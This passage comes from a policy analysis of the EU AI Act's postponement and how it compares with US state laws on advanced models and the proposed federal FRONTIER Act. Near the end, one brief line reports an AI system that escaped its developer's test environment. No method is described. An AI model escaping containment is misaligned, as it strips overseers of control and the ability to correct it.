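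| 23 July 2026 | The Commission fines Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act |
| 24 July 2026 | President Trump announces a trade investigation in response |
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |

The missing standards are the best-documented cause. They would turn the Act's general duties, such as managing risk or using good data, into detailed specifications. A company that follows a standard can presume that it complies with those duties once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal, but the EU had not done this for any of them by June 2026. Member states had also named few of the bodies that certify products, and certification takes nine months to two years. This second problem matters less for hiring and credit systems, because most of their providers can assess their own compliance.

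Late standards explain why the EU needed a delay, but governments could have sped up the work or given companies a shorter extension. Worries about competitiveness probably made a long delay easier to accept. The Commission that took office in late 2024 had promised to simplify regulation, and Sweden, the Czech Republic and Spain had called for a delay months before the proposal. Large technology companies also lobbied for a delay, but their influence is hard to isolate because several governments already wanted one.

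American trade pressure fits the timing less well. Lutnick's remarks made the news after the proposal, and Trump announced the investigation after the Parliament had voted. The pressure may still have played some part, since American officials had complained earlier. Vice President Vance, for example, criticised "excessive regulation" in Paris in February 2025. But Helberg's main complaint was about the Digital Markets Act, and the Commission later fined Google under that act.

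The EU's choice of which rules to postpone is also evidence against American pressure as the main cause. It postponed the high-risk duties, which fall on European banks, employers and manufacturers as well as on American companies, but not the rules for general-purpose models, which weigh most heavily on American developers. This may be partly because model developers could already use the Code of Practice to show compliance, while companies with high-risk systems had no finished standards.

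The retreat weakens the case for a Brussels effect more for some products than for others. Medical devices were among the most likely to spread European rules abroad, and their makers now have until August 2028 to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got no similar delay for their models.

Perugini sees a danger for the remaining rules too, arguing that Europe loses control over AI when it postpones its laws and suffers for it when it enforces them. Trump's announced investigation would use Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which the United States used to impose tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018. The Google fine was unrelated to the AI Act, but a fine on an American model developer could provoke the same response. Section 301 investigations typically finish within a year, so the Commission may have to decide on its first AI Act fines while American tariffs are pending.

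## Whether an American law becomes unnecessary or inevitable

In August 2025, OpenAI came close to arguing that European rules make some American ones unnecessary. It had just said it would sign the EU's Code of Practice, and California's legislature was working on an AI safety bill, SB 53. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, OpenAI (2025) urged the state to align its rules with the Code and with AI companies' agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. PYMNTS quoted OpenAI as writing that the Code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California", and reported that OpenAI wanted the state to presume that companies that had signed the Code also complied with state rules.

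In its own summary of the letter, OpenAI called for "clear national standards" in place of a patchwork of state rules. But if signing the European Code were enough to satisfy California, the state's own requirements would add little. SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, lets California accept a federal standard for reporting incidents in place of its own, but not the European Code.

### What European compliance leaves out

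OpenAI's argument has merit when Americans use the same model that a company has tested for Europe. But the AI Act leaves several gaps that only an American law can fill.

The AI Office's orders apply only in the EU, and the office has no duty to act for someone in Ohio harmed by a model. The AI Act makes companies report serious incidents to European authorities, while California's SB 53 makes them report to the state. SB 53 also protects an engineer in San Francisco who reports certain dangers at an AI lab, which European whistleblower law generally does not.

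Americans also see less of companies' safety practices than European regulators do. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter gives its full safety framework to the AI Office and may publish only a summary. xAI signed that chapter, but Bullock, who studies AI law, writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the framework xAI published for California describes its safety practices only in "cursory and general terms" and that the state has no realistic way to make it publish more. To fill this gap, an American law would therefore need a realistic way to make companies publish more.

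The Act doesn't cover a hiring tool that a company sells only to American employers, or AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an American company built a targeting system for the Pentagon on a model it also sold in Europe, the model would have gone through European testing, but the Act wouldn't cover the changes made for the military or how the military used the system.

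The US government has its own national security concerns. In June 2026 it used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its Fable 5 model, and in practice Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone. Bullock argues that officials had to improvise with powers not designed for advanced AI, and that the company got no due process. Only an American law could give the government better powers or the company a right to be heard.

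Americans also have no vote on the Act. When the EU postponed its rules for hiring and credit systems by 16 months, Americans who had hoped to benefit from them had to wait too.

Some American politicians object to relying on foreign law at all. Jeff Le, a technology policy consultant, says in *European Union AI regulation is both model and warning for U.S. lawmakers* (Gross, 2025) that lawmakers in both parties don't want another country's laws deciding American rules. His is one consultant's account of private conversations, but it fits what politicians have said in public. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, told a House hearing in May 2025 that "we'd be wise to study" Europe's approach to protecting consumers online. Even she was talking about learning from European law rather than relying on it, and a year later she was co-writing an American law.

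### Whether companies want a matching American law

On Bradford's theory, an American law is inevitable only if companies bound by European rules lobby for the same rules at home. Developers of the most advanced models have little incentive to do so. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI all sell in Europe, so none would gain much over the others if Congress copied the European rules.

Hiring software fits the theory better. A company that sells in both Munich and Cleveland will have to pay to comply with the European rules, while a competitor that sells only in Cleveland will not. But the European duties for hiring systems don't start until December 2027, so the first company has little reason yet to lobby for the same duties in Ohio. If the theory is right, it should start lobbying around that date.

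Some American developers have asked for American rules without citing the cost of European ones. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, arguing that it would create a level playing field by making safety disclosures mandatory. This argument resembles Bradford's mechanism, except that Anthropic wanted its rivals to match disclosures it already made voluntarily.

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed a year earlier, by adding cybersecurity rules and requiring companies to monitor models during training. It cited the break-in as its reason, according to Alex Goryachev (2026). *OpenAI's Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy and Govern* (Willing, 2026) reports that OpenAI also backed "compatible" state laws that could become the basis of a national framework.

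Europe may still have made it easier for OpenAI to change its position, because a company that already writes a safety framework for the AI Office loses less by accepting a similar duty at home. That would make an American law more likely, but this effect is weaker than the one Bradford describes.

### The attempt at an agreement

The EU and the United States could also have aligned their rules by agreement. The Trade and Technology Council, a forum they created in 2021, published a joint AI roadmap in December 2022. The two sides planned to agree on shared terminology, develop tools to measure how trustworthy and risky AI systems are, cooperate on international technical standards, and track new risks together.

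The clearest result was a glossary, which defined 65 AI terms in its first edition in May 2023. The two sides published an expanded edition in April 2024. Shared definitions can help a company use one set of documents in both places, but they don't oblige it to test anything. The roadmap was a work plan, not a treaty, and both sides kept the right to regulate as they chose.

The Council's ministers held their sixth meeting in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024. The forum then became inactive, and after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 the two sides argued over tariffs and EU digital law instead. In autumn 2026 France proposed that the G7 countries coordinate their safety evaluations of advanced models and share information about incidents. The Trump administration blocked the plan, according to *Can Congress Narrow the Transatlantic Tech Divide?* (Echikson and Bologa, 2026).

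### Colorado's version of the high-risk rules

American lawmakers could still have copied the Act on their own, which would be a de jure effect. Colorado came closest with a law it passed in May 2024, the same month the Council of the EU adopted the Act. Like the Act, it used the term "high-risk" for AI systems that play a large part in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing and health care. It also divided duties between developers and the organisations that use their systems, and required risk management, impact assessments and, in many cases, a chance to appeal to a human.

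The shared vocabulary and structure suggest that European ideas influenced the law, but Colorado changed them a lot. Its law was mainly about discrimination and required companies to use "reasonable care", a familiar idea in American law. It had no equivalent of the European procedure for checking a system before sale. A company could defend itself by showing, among other things, that it followed the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency.

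The law did not survive in that form. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations, and in August 2025 the legislature moved the law's start date from February to June 2026. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), a commentary from the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center, lists Colorado among the states that rolled back or narrowed their laws because of an order President Trump signed in December 2025. The order may have added pressure, but Colorado had postponed its law four months earlier. The EU postponed its own high-risk rules after Colorado did, so Colorado's delay did not follow Europe's example either.

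### The state laws on advanced models

Three states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. All three laws require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report on new models and tell the state about serious incidents. The commentary from George Washington University says the laws appear coordinated and move American regulation towards "a legal construct comparable to the EU's AI Act".

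The table compares the state laws, using details from Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), with the European rules.

| | EU Act and Code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold (operations in training) | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
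| Outside checks | Independent tests of the model, with exceptions | None required | None required | Independent audit of safety practices |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |

The Code and the state laws both made an existing practice among AI companies mandatory, so they would be similar even if the states had not copied the Code. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind.

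California's earlier bill, SB 1047, supports this explanation. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and it would have required written safety protocols, outside audits and incident reports. Newsom vetoed it that September, two months before the first draft of the European Code appeared. The Code therefore could not have influenced the bill, though the AI Act, which was already law by then, could have.

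The states' computing threshold also comes from an American source, an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. It is ten times the European threshold. The later laws may have borrowed details from the Code, which came out two months before Newsom signed SB 53, but their main features were already available in the United States.

Like the AI Act, California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. This may be another case of copying, but the drafters could have taken the idea from years of American debate about documenting datasets. The resemblance alone doesn't show which source they used.

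### Few copies elsewhere

Few other countries have copied the Act. In an article for CEPA that appears to date from 2025, Bologa found that Peru had followed the European model, only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks, and Norway was incorporating the Act into its own law. Norway is a special case because it belongs to the European Economic Area and routinely adopts EU market rules. But Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended.

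South Korea borrowed the European language of risk and transparency but left out the heavy checks before launch, and its fines are capped at 30 million won (about €21,000). The UK, Japan, Singapore, Australia and New Zealand chose lighter approaches. This tally is now out of date. Vietnam, for example, passed a law in December 2025 that sorts AI systems by risk. Even so, the European approach to AI has spread far less than the GDPR did.

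Bologa reports several reasons scholars give for why other governments might not copy the Act. It is hard to copy because it combines product safety, fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one complicated law. The EU also moved ahead of international efforts to agree on AI rules, and many governments expect more benefit than harm from AI. Bologa thought a serious AI accident might lead governments to use the Act as a template. The United States had such an incident in July 2026, but members of Congress turned to the state laws instead.

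### Washington's attempts to replace the state laws

For most of 2025, the federal debate was about stopping state AI laws. A large Republican budget bill included preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, until the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order that threatened to withhold federal funding from states whose AI laws conflicted with national policy. An executive order can't cancel state laws by itself. California kept SB 53, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month, and Illinois followed in 2026.

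The order was mostly a response to the states, which had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year. Europe served as a warning in the wider debate. At the hearing in May 2025, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said American companies risked being caught between the Brussels effect and a "Sacramento effect" of excessive state rules.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support preemption. According to Bullock, Trahan wrote that Mythos persuaded her to join him. On 4 June they released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act.

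The draft would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and hire auditors licensed by CAISI. In return, it would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, describes the draft as a way to "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois laws. Bullock found that parts of its transparency section came almost word for word from SB 53, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) traces other provisions to earlier bipartisan bills in Congress.

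The draft would have overridden the state rules that most resemble the AI Act. Trahan's office lists AB 2013 among them, along with part of another California law that requires companies to watermark AI-generated images, audio and video. If Congress removed those requirements, Americans would depend more on the training summaries and marks that companies produce for Europe. This is the best case for European rules replacing American ones, although companies could limit some of the marks to European users.

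The George Washington University commentary argues that the draft was stricter than the AI Act because it required outside audits, while the EU lets manufacturers declare their own products compliant. That comparison uses the EU's rules for high-risk systems, but the draft covered advanced models, for which the European Code already calls for independent testing in many cases. The draft's auditors would also have judged whether the company's safety practices were adequate.

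Europe appears only indirectly in the sponsors' case for the draft, as a competitor. In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Obernolte and Trahan warned that other nations were shaping AI standards around their own interests and that the United States "shouldn't cede that ground". The draft also told federal agencies to seek alliances with friendly governments on technical standards, which would have revived some of the Trade and Technology Council's work without adopting the AI Act.

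Industry, labour and civil society groups opposed the draft, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The White House had also been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Bullock supported its federal safety rules but thought its preemption so broad that the draft would do more harm than good.

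On 23 July the sponsors introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act. One supporter quoted by Capitol Releases praised its narrower preemption, while the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that it still overrode state protections and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. In the announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026), the sponsors gave domestic reasons for the bill and did not mention Europe. They wanted to avoid a patchwork of state laws, and one of them, Erin Houchin, cited an AI system that had just escaped from its developer's test environment.

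Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until the House passed AI safeguards (CBS News, 2026, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

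### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. The next day, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, estimated that they could end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. On those provisional figures, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators to reach 67 votes and, if every member voted, 29 Republican representatives to reach 290. President Trump can therefore still block a federal AI law unless many Republicans vote to override him.

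Hashim nonetheless expects Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027, and thinks Trump might sign it because AI has become a more prominent issue and the companies are softening their opposition. Smith (2026) is more cautious in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, arguing that the elections could bring a federal standard and closer ties to Europe but won't end the patchwork of state laws. Echikson and Bologa also think the US and Europe could move closer on AI safety, but report that European politicians are wary of expecting too much while Trump controls trade and foreign policy.

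A federal law now looks more likely than it did a year ago, mainly because of the state laws, the incidents involving American models and the election. It could also go further than Europe's. Hashim expects the new bill to require testing and government approval of the most powerful models, whereas the AI Act lets companies release general-purpose models without prior approval. By Bradford's reasoning, companies subject to such a law would have less to change for Europe, and Europeans might benefit from American rules.
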